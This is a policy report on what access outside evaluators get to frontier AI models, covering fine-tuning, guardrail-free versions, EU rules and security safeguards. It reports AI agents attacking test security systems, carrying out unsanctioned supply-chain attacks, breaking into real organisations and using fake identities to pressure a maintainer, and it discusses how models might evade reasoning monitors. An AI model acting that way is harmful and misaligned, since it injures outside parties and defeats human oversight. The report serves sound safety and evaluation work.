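A guardrail-free model is a poor guide to how the deployed model tends to behave. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also affect whether it stays within its instructions on ordinary tasks, and turning off the filters removes a check that applies to real users. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the hacking problem they were given. According to figures quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models without their production safeguards and cautions that the results don't describe normal use.

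## The access evaluators have received and what rules require

Developers can make a helpful-only version of any of their models, but outside evaluators depend on what a developer agrees to share. Developers have usually let them prompt a model shortly before its release, sometimes with the filters off or the refusal training left out.

### Early tests of GPT-4 and Gemini

OpenAI let ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. ARC Evals tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself to other computers, and found the versions it tried ineffective at this. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The tests therefore gave a lower bound on what an earlier, weaker version could do.

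ARC Evals tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the same half-year, but then seems to have had no special access to unreleased models for about a year. Other evaluators also had little access. Google gave several outside groups a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". They could prompt it through a chat window or an API, and turn its safety filters down or off. Some groups worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week, so the number of weeks is a poor measure of how much testing they did.

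In October 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), said that for high-quality testing it needed a helpful-only version of the model alongside the version the developer planned to release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It argued that evaluators have to bring out a model's full capabilities before they can judge how dangerous the model is or whether its safeguards are sufficient.

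The institute also wanted regular discussions with developers' technical staff that would cover the developers' test results, so that it could calibrate its own. It wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, since logged questions could reveal what it was testing for.

This list left out model families, which the UK government had recommended a year earlier. The institute was instead considering "proxy" models, which only had to be similar to the final model, so developers could share them sooner and give evaluators more time. The institute said it was still an open scientific question how similar a proxy had to be.

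### What developers reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing by November 2025. It relied on the developers' own accounts, taken from company documents and survey answers. The table combines these accounts with some of the better-documented tests from other years.

| Developer and model | Evaluator | Most extensive access reported | Time |
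|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | ARC Evals | Prompting earlier versions, no fine-tuning | Undisclosed |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Undisclosed | Prompting, with adjustable filters | "A number of weeks" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | METR, AISI and seven others | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | 2 to 3 weeks at most |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI, Apollo Research | Prompting early versions | Less than a week |
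| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Undisclosed | Prompting, with filters off | 3 to 5 weeks at most |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than 5 weeks at most |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Undisclosed |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
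| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | Prompting with cyber classifiers off; raw reasoning in some tests | "Limited", length undisclosed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | Prompting through an API | 10 business days |

Three developers reported that at least one evaluator had a "helpful-only" or base model. The survey grouped the two together, which makes a failed test harder to interpret. It also asked for the highest level of access any evaluator received, so OpenAI's answer doesn't show which of the nine organisations that tested GPT-5 had the version without guardrails. If a biology evaluator had it and a cybersecurity evaluator didn't, a low score would be much stronger evidence of limited capability in biology than in cybersecurity.

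None of the four developers that named a highest level of access mentioned fine-tuning, activations or gradients. Yet customers could fine-tune some of these companies' models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google offered supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model, through its cloud service. OpenAI offered it for three sizes of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning for o4-mini. Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model.

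These services are only a partial substitute for the access AISI requested. Google and Anthropic kept safety measures in place, which could stop an evaluator from training on dangerous demonstrations. Customers also get a model after its release, when a bad evaluation result can no longer prevent the release.

Meta and DeepSeek disclosed nothing about outside testing of Llama 4 and R1, but they published the weights, so outsiders could fine-tune both models and remove their refusals. Alibaba also disclosed nothing about outside testing of Qwen3-Max and kept its weights private, which made it the hardest of the eight leading models for outsiders to check.

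The timing of a test affects what the developer can do about the result. OpenAI said that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. The results could inform the public release but came too late to address any risk from internal use. xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests had finished before broad internal deployment, although Z.ai's statement covered only tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence.

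Developers also differ in how much control they keep over the findings. Evaluators who tested GPT-5 before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card, though METR published its full report. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review that could lead to redactions. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Z.ai said its evaluators could publish after release without asking permission.

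### How much time evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects published testing times. It is a secondary source, and an AI model did most of the research, which a person spot-checked, but it quotes the developers' and evaluators' reports.

In 2024, METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and 6 with o1-preview. It later had 7 days with GPT-4.5 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. GPT-5 seems to have had the longest documented access period among recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to respond before releasing the model on 7 August.

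Access periods haven't steadily lengthened since then. In early 2026 AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5 that April. Many developers don't publish how long evaluators had, so these figures may not be typical.

Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. That decision was probably more useful to readers than a clean result from a quick test. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but if the model recognises them, evaluators may need to develop new ones.

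Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations have recently improved in some cases, with access to reasoning traces and longer testing periods. They still find that evaluators get inconsistent access, often can't verify the information they receive, and have days rather than weeks to test.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI says that, with the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

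The strict filters on a model like this would interfere with a test of its hacking abilities. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI wrote that it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers". It had done so earlier in the year for GPT-5.6 Sol, in an evaluation where some agents acted against real targets.

In September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or a service that the target relies on. With the cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*).

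Because the classifiers were off, the result doesn't show how often the released product would complete such an attack.

The increase could also come partly from greater skill. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 32% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Astra in 91%. The completion rates would be 6.4% and 29.1%, almost exactly the reported rates, even though the models were equally inclined to attack. Astra is certainly more skilled. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, describes tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, in which success on the easy tasks rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. To find out whether Astra is also more inclined to attack, evaluators have to compare how often each model tries.

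OpenAI's own test results were more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. The two sets of results are consistent, because ordinary coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for an attack than a simulated network does. But a reader of OpenAI's results alone would not have expected AISI's.

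AISI also tested whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve about half of mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could do so only for problems that take under 4 minutes. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring.

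These tests needed different kinds of access. AISI examined some of Astra's raw reasoning and found it generally understandable, though compressed. For its cyber evaluations, it planned to monitor summaries of the reasoning, but the ordinary API often didn't supply them, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated attacks.

AISI had too little time to complete its monitoring tests on multi-step tasks, where a model would have the most activity to conceal. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra actually evades monitors. With more time and the same access, AISI could have answered part of that question.

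### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI contains detailed provisions on evaluators' access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary guidance for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it commits to following it, though doing so is not conclusive proof that it complies with the Act. The provisions on outside testing cover models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

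Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test such a model as part of its full risk assessment, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already judged safe. The second is for a signatory that searches early but can't appoint suitable evaluators, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

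Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluators should receive "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". They should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and past test results, along with enough computing power and engineering support. The support should help them find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

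How much of this a signatory must provide depends on what counts as "appropriate". The Code defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the method that developers of these models accept as best. If no developer gave evaluators access to gradients, a signatory could argue that withholding them was best practice. Charnock and colleagues treat the three standards as successive levels, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more innovative. However, the Code doesn't specify which standard applies to which model.

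Other definitions favour wider access. The Code says that "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so activations and gradients are part of adequate access rather than just examples of it. But "as appropriate" comes immediately before them in the list, and a developer could rely on that phrase to leave them out.

Under the condition "if it exists", a signatory doesn't have to make a helpful-only version. But if it has none, the Code still calls for access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest mitigations. A developer that has used a helpful-only version for its own tests can't say that none exists. OpenAI, for example, used one to test Astra on the most dangerous kinds of biological design.

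Appendix 3.2 names fine-tuning as a way to elicit what a model can do, though the list of access doesn't include it. The appendix requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, minimise the risk of sandbagging, and match what the relevant attackers could do. Under Appendix 3.3, tests should also check whether safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning.

Outside evaluators have to meet the same requirements, because Appendix 3.5 applies the whole of Appendix 3 to their tests. If realistic attackers could fine-tune a model, an evaluator who can only prompt it can't test everything those attackers could do. The best reading is therefore that evaluators need fine-tuning access at least for models with public weights or a fine-tuning service. A developer could reply that its own staff did the fine-tuning and the outside evaluators did other tests, and the text doesn't clearly rule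 this out.

The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, compared with the three weeks METR had with GPT-5 and the three days AISI had with Opus 4.6. The figure is an example, so a shorter test isn't automatically a breach, but the developer would need a good reason for it.

### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories may provide this access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model are also exempt from this measure.

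Measure 3.5 is worded more firmly than Appendix 3.4, because "as appropriate" doesn't qualify the right to the version with the fewest mitigations. A signatory can still limit who gets that version by setting the selection criteria, which it must publish, and may admit fewer people to it than to the ordinary version. The measure doesn't mention fine-tuning, activations or gradients.

It also bars signatories from training on evaluators' tests without permission, and from retaliating against evaluators for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory can delay publication by at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Many agreements that developers described in 2025 gave evaluators less freedom, although those agreements mostly covered tests before release.

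Before a model goes on sale, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the access and other resources outside evaluators had, or arrange for the evaluators to send this information themselves. If there were no outside evaluators, the developer must explain why. The report must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited, which is close to the double reporting that Bowen and colleagues wanted. But the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only as necessary, so the AI Office may know far more about access than the public does.

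### AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum

Evaluators and developers have also written their own guidance. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that it sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

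This ties access to the question the evaluator is trying to answer, but a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what is sufficient. Charnock and colleagues note that neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when each method is necessary. AEF-1 states that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems, the same number as in the Code.

The Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices members use or are considering, and expressly doesn't set standards. It also says that access should depend on the purpose of the test. Someone checking a developer's results may need a nearly identical version of the model, with the original prompts and scoring rules. Someone trying to break the safeguards needs a version with representative safeguards and a list of known weaknesses. Someone reviewing the developer's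 methods may need only documents.

The Forum says that a representative version of the model and existing documentation "may be sufficient" for evaluators who bring their own tests, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". AISI had called that kind of version essential the year before. The Forum also says developers should provide only the minimum information necessary and protect training data and weights.

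The Forum's own findings support AISI's position. It reports that safety training often makes only shallow changes and leaves harmful capabilities accessible. A test of the finished model could miss those capabilities.

| Source | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Model family | Guardrail-free version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (2024) | Needs it | Needs it | Not listed | Needs it, with switchable safeguards |
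| EU Code, before release | Requires it | Names it as a method, but not as a form of access | Not listed | Requires the version with the fewest mitigations, as appropriate |
| EU Code, after release | Requires it | Not listed | Not listed | Requires the version with the fewest mitigations |
| AEF-1 | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
| Frontier Model Forum | Suggests it may be sufficient | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Suggests it may be helpful |

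Access to model families has the least support. The Code entitles evaluators to different versions of the same model, such as one with fewer safeguards, but not to smaller models trained the same way. An evaluator could ask for test results on earlier models, which the Code lists as information to share where appropriate. Those results would help with forecasting only if the models differed in known ways.

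The Code requires developers to describe to the AI Office, in general terms, how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of later models may differ. The AI Office should also learn about scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. Outside evaluators have no matching right to this information, so they can't use it to check a developer's forecast.

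This is probably because the rules are meant to help a company decide whether to release a particular model, and a forecast of the next model rarely affects that decision.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic committed to this on its own. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match it.

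Embedding evaluators inside a company could solve problems that more API access would not. Over several months, they could follow a model through training and examine checkpoints and smaller models as they appear, instead of receiving a nearly finished product a week before release. They could also see how the company uses its models internally, which matters if the riskiest use begins before the public release.

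An evaluator who works inside an AI company might be allowed to read internal reports but not to train a model or prompt a helpful-only version. To compare this evaluator's findings with those of an outside team, readers need to know which models the evaluator could use and whether they could fine-tune them.

Embedded evaluators may also find it harder to stay independent. Under the Code, evaluators are independent and external only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The Code also calls for contracts and conflict-of-interest policies that keep their conclusions free from the developer's control. An evaluator whose salary comes from the developer, or whose work stops if the developer withdraws its support, might not meet that definition, even with deeper access than anyone else outside the staff.

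## The risks of deeper access and ways to limit them

Developers have good reasons to limit access as well as self-interested ones. Someone who copies a leading model's parameters gets the results of very expensive research for free and can remove the model's refusals. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers also want to protect their architecture, training methods and datasets. Competitors could copy these, and the datasets may contain personal or copyrighted material.

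A developer can provide all four forms of access without handing over the model's parameters, so most of the risks are smaller than that of having them stolen. The risks also differ between forms.

### What each form of access could give away

A competitor that can prompt a model could use the replies to train its own. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives the example of DeepSeek. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company may have done this through OpenAI's API. Any paying customer could try this, so an evaluator who only prompts the model adds little risk unless they get higher usage limits or see raw reasoning that customers don't.

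Token probabilities reveal more, because they contain traces of the model's architecture. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model's width, d, is 8,000. The model produces 100,000 logits at each step, but they can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, because they are all computed from the same 8,000 numbers. Someone who collects the logits from well over 8,000 different prompts can find d by counting the independent directions. Log-probabilities are nearly as informative, since they differ from the logits only by a constant at each step.

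Knowing a model's width helps a competitor guess its size but is far from enough to copy it. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements with evaluators could plausibly address this risk. A developer could also return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which makes the width harder to work out but prevents evaluators from measuring very rare outputs.

Fine-tuning can produce a model that helps with attacks. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluator's datasets and methods for getting past safeguards could also aid misuse if they leaked. A dataset that brings out one model's knowledge of pathogens might well work on an open-weight model too, so deleting the fine-tuned model after the test doesn't remove the whole risk.

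Access to model families mainly reveals commercial information. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A competitor who saw the loss of four models and the compute used to train each could judge how far ahead the developer was. If the developer supplies only the ratios between the compute figures, the competitor can't see how much compute the developer used but can still see how quickly the developer's models improve with scale.

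Guardrail-free models are the most dangerous if a password leaks. A thief who gets into an evaluator's account for one can immediately ask for help with a cyberattack, whereas a thief using the ordinary model still has to get past its refusals and filters. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could misuse a guardrail-free model in the same way.

Deeper access also takes up the time of company staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work. Few employees may have the experience to do this, and a longer test may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to liaise with evaluators and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

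### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of threat. They drew on three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack easier but isn't the main way to carry it out, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows five rows of their ratings.

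| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and logits | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
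| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the highest risk, and prompting and evaluation results as the lowest. They describe the ratings as indicative and expect to revise them. Google supported the project, and many of the people consulted work for organisations with a direct interest in how much access evaluators get.

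The matrix is least useful for the two forms of access that developers most often withhold. It puts fine-tuning in the same row as direct editing of the parameters, although their consequences can differ greatly. Hurel and colleagues worry about tampering because a changed model affects everyone who uses it afterwards. But an evaluator who fine-tunes through an API normally gets a separate copy, which reaches other users only if the developer releases it.

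The matrix also has no row for guardrail-free models. Prompting one counts as black-box access, which the matrix rates among the safest kinds, even though the model has no safeguards to bypass. A developer who relied on the ratings might guard an evaluator's fine-tuning account closely but give an account for a guardrail-free model no more protection than an ordinary account.

Most of the real cases in the RUSI report did not involve evaluators. In the closest one, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full parameters soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a strong argument against sending people the parameters, but it is little evidence about the risks of access through an API. A more relevant case for API access is from 2025, when thieves stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot connected to many companies' Salesforce accounts, and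 used them to take large amounts of customer data. An evaluator's credentials could be a similar weak point, even if the developer protects its own systems well.

### What went wrong in external tests in 2026

In July 2026, models under test acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

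Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The size of this difference is uncertain because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's behaviour could have raised the count for several later runs.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so no model had to break out of its test environment. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents live or had told them to stay off the internet or leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve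 the task without going beyond its intended scope.

Anthropic found a different failure in tests with the security company Irregular. According to Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available. Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations. This happened in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed.

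None of the three had noticed the break-in before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular, where OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an unnamed source said the companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

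All these incidents show that a test environment shouldn't depend on the model's good behaviour, or on one organisation's assumption about what another has switched off. But they aren't evidence that evaluators had too much access to the models. No evaluator misused a model, and nobody stole one or leaked a developer's secrets. Anthropic says the models in its incidents ran without classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only versions. None of the incidents involved an evaluator's fine-tuning.

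The classifiers might have stopped some of the actions. AISI hasn't reported how often the same models acted this way with the classifiers on, so its results don't show how much switching them off changed the models' behavior. Models have also attacked real systems during developers' own tests, and denying outsiders access would not have prevented those attacks.

### Isolated test environments

Evaluators can most directly prevent incidents like those in July by controlling what the model can reach. They can block all outside connections by default, supply copies of the software the model needs, and open a connection only when the test can't work without it. AISI now plans to require a specific reason for internet access in its cyber exercises. It is also building finer network controls and live monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the test's scope. In addition, it is adding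 checks that the model can solve each task in the intended way.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. A model that can't download tools may look less capable than it is, and it may behave differently if it detects that the network is artificial.

An isolated environment also can't protect the developer from a dishonest evaluator. It limits what the model can do to the outside world, but an evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for a dangerous procedure can write down the answer.

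### Keeping the model on the developer's servers

Under structured access, the evaluator uses the model through a restricted interface and never holds a copy of it. To fine-tune the model, the evaluator uploads training examples and chooses the settings. The developer's software then trains a separate copy, which the evaluator prompts through a private account. When the test ends, the developer closes the account and deletes the copy. The same approach could let an evaluator run approved calculations on activations or gradients.

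Keeping the model on the developer's servers removes the easiest way to steal it, since the evaluator has no file to copy or lose. The developer can also limit the evaluator's account to what the test needs, require a physical security key to log in, record the account's use and set it to expire automatically. These measures matter because many threats don't require a skilled attacker. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists threats ranging from accidentally posting an access key in public to espionage by a government. Automatic expiry limits the damage from a leaked key, but a government with enough resources might attack the developer's servers directly.

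Structured access protects a model less when the interface returns detailed information about the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which activations and gradients helped people reconstruct parts of a model. A developer can limit the number of queries or return only summaries, but these limits also restrict what an evaluator can test.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Developers that sell fine-tuning can screen each customer's data for harmful examples, but this is not enough to catch every harmful training job. For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight such jobs from earlier research. No single example in these jobs looked harmful, and ordinary content moderation missed all eight.

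An AI agent then screened the fine-tuning jobs. It could read the training data and compare the model before and after training, and it gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%.

The 1% figure is imprecise because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. When the researchers set the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm, the agent caught only 6.2% of the harmful jobs. False alarms would also be a problem on a large public service. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, the agent would correctly flag about 0.6 jobs per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 10, so only around 5% of the flagged jobs would be harmful.

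Screening is even less suitable for an evaluator, because a good filter would block the work that the developer has agreed to allow. Egler and colleagues had a similar problem and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, because the safeguards on the more capable Opus 4 made it refuse to engage with some of the dangerous material.

A developer could instead approve the evaluator and the purpose of the training in advance, then screen for training jobs that don't fit the agreement. If an account approved for hacking tests uploads biology data, someone may have stolen its password.

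### On-site work, vetting and contracts

Evaluators could also do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries, such as document-review rooms, escorts, staff screening and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. Working on site makes it harder to take files away and gives evaluators quick access to technical staff.

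Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work for security but think it is not currently feasible as a general system. Governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty or as potential spies, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to organise visits. These obstacles are greatest for compulsory international inspections and hardly apply to an American non-profit visiting an American company by agreement. Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

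Working on equipment that the developer controls is a disadvantage for evaluators. They may have to leave their own tools behind, and the developer can see what they do. Embedded evaluators would face the same problem for months instead of days.

Before giving access, a developer can check the evaluator's staff and security. A contract can require confidentiality, secure storage, deletion of data and prompt notice of a breach. Hurel and colleagues also recommend banning evaluators from keeping data that could be used to train a copy of the model. The developer has to word this ban carefully, because evaluators need to keep transcripts to support their findings.

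Contracts mostly work by threatening penalties, which don't deter a foreign intelligence service and can't recover a stolen model. Heavy security requirements may also exclude universities and small non-profits, leaving the work to a few large contractors and government institutes. Tlaie and Farrell add that confidentiality terms shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers. An evaluator who can't report a serious danger without breaking a contract gives the public much less assurance.

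### Evaluators have secrets too

Most of these measures protect the developer, but evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, those questions may end up in the training data, and the next model may score well without being more capable. A developer could also tune the model to a known test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's use of software that could detect an emissions test and change how the car ran during it. Questions about weapons or hacking may contain information that a government doesn't want to share with a company.

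They call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Evaluators and developers each need something that the other wants to keep secret. An evaluator may need activations that would help someone copy the model, and the developer may need to read the test questions to check that the evaluator is following the rules.

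Structured access helps protect the developer's model but makes it harder for evaluators to keep their test questions private, because every prompt passes through the developer's servers. Some companies offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it isn't clear that evaluators get this option or could verify that the company complies. For this reason, the organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

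Fine-tuning exposes more of an evaluation to the developer than prompting does. An evaluator who uploads demonstrations gives the developer worked answers as well as questions. In reinforcement learning, the scoring program may also have to run on the developer's servers. Evaluators can keep the final test questions out of the training set, but they still have to send those questions to the trained model.

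The July incidents could make the conflict worse, because developers now have a better reason to watch external tests live, while AISI has asked for guarantees that they won't log its tests. Evaluators could do the monitoring themselves and send the developer only alerts about actions outside the agreed scope. The developer would then have to trust the evaluator's monitoring, which missed the behaviour for three days in July.

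Keeping methods secret from the developer can also make an evaluation worse. After one of METR's early tests, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that giving evaluators more access and information would provide much of the same benefit without compromising their independence. This argument seems right for test questions but is less convincing for general methods, which an evaluator can usually describe without revealing the questions.

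### Secure enclaves and trusted intermediaries

A secure enclave could protect both sides at once. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read. In a typical design, the test would work as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and both sides check that it matches.
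3. The developer sends the encrypted model, the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, and only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of enclave on a small scale. In the demonstration Bucknall and colleagues describe, the enclave could only run a benchmark, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture but not its parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect both sides' inputs, but didn't know whether the technology could handle models with billions of parameters. They also warned that a very capable attacker might infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

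Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended investigation. An evaluator studying deception has to read long transcripts, change the prompts and try again, which is difficult if both sides must approve each program. An agent that uses outside tools also sends information out of the enclave.

Other cryptographic methods are further from practical use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is far from ready for modern language models. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model passed a test without revealing its parameters, but Bucknall and colleagues found that existing proposals still let the developer see the whole audit.

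A simpler option is for a neutral organisation that both sides trust to hold the model and the questions, and to run the test. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and the organisation becomes an attractive target for thieves. Developers have little reason to agree while evaluations are voluntary, since they can refuse an evaluator's conditions without penalty.

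### Whether fine-tuning access is already within reach

Charnock and colleagues claim that leading companies could already provide AL2, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning. They base this on their view that AL2 is unlikely to create significant security risks and that companies could manage the remaining risks with APIs, enclaves and confidentiality agreements.

The technical part of the claim is well supported. Companies already sell fine-tuning through APIs, and some have offered token probabilities and control over sampling. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses. Fine-tuning through an API doesn't depend on enclaves, which matters because Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

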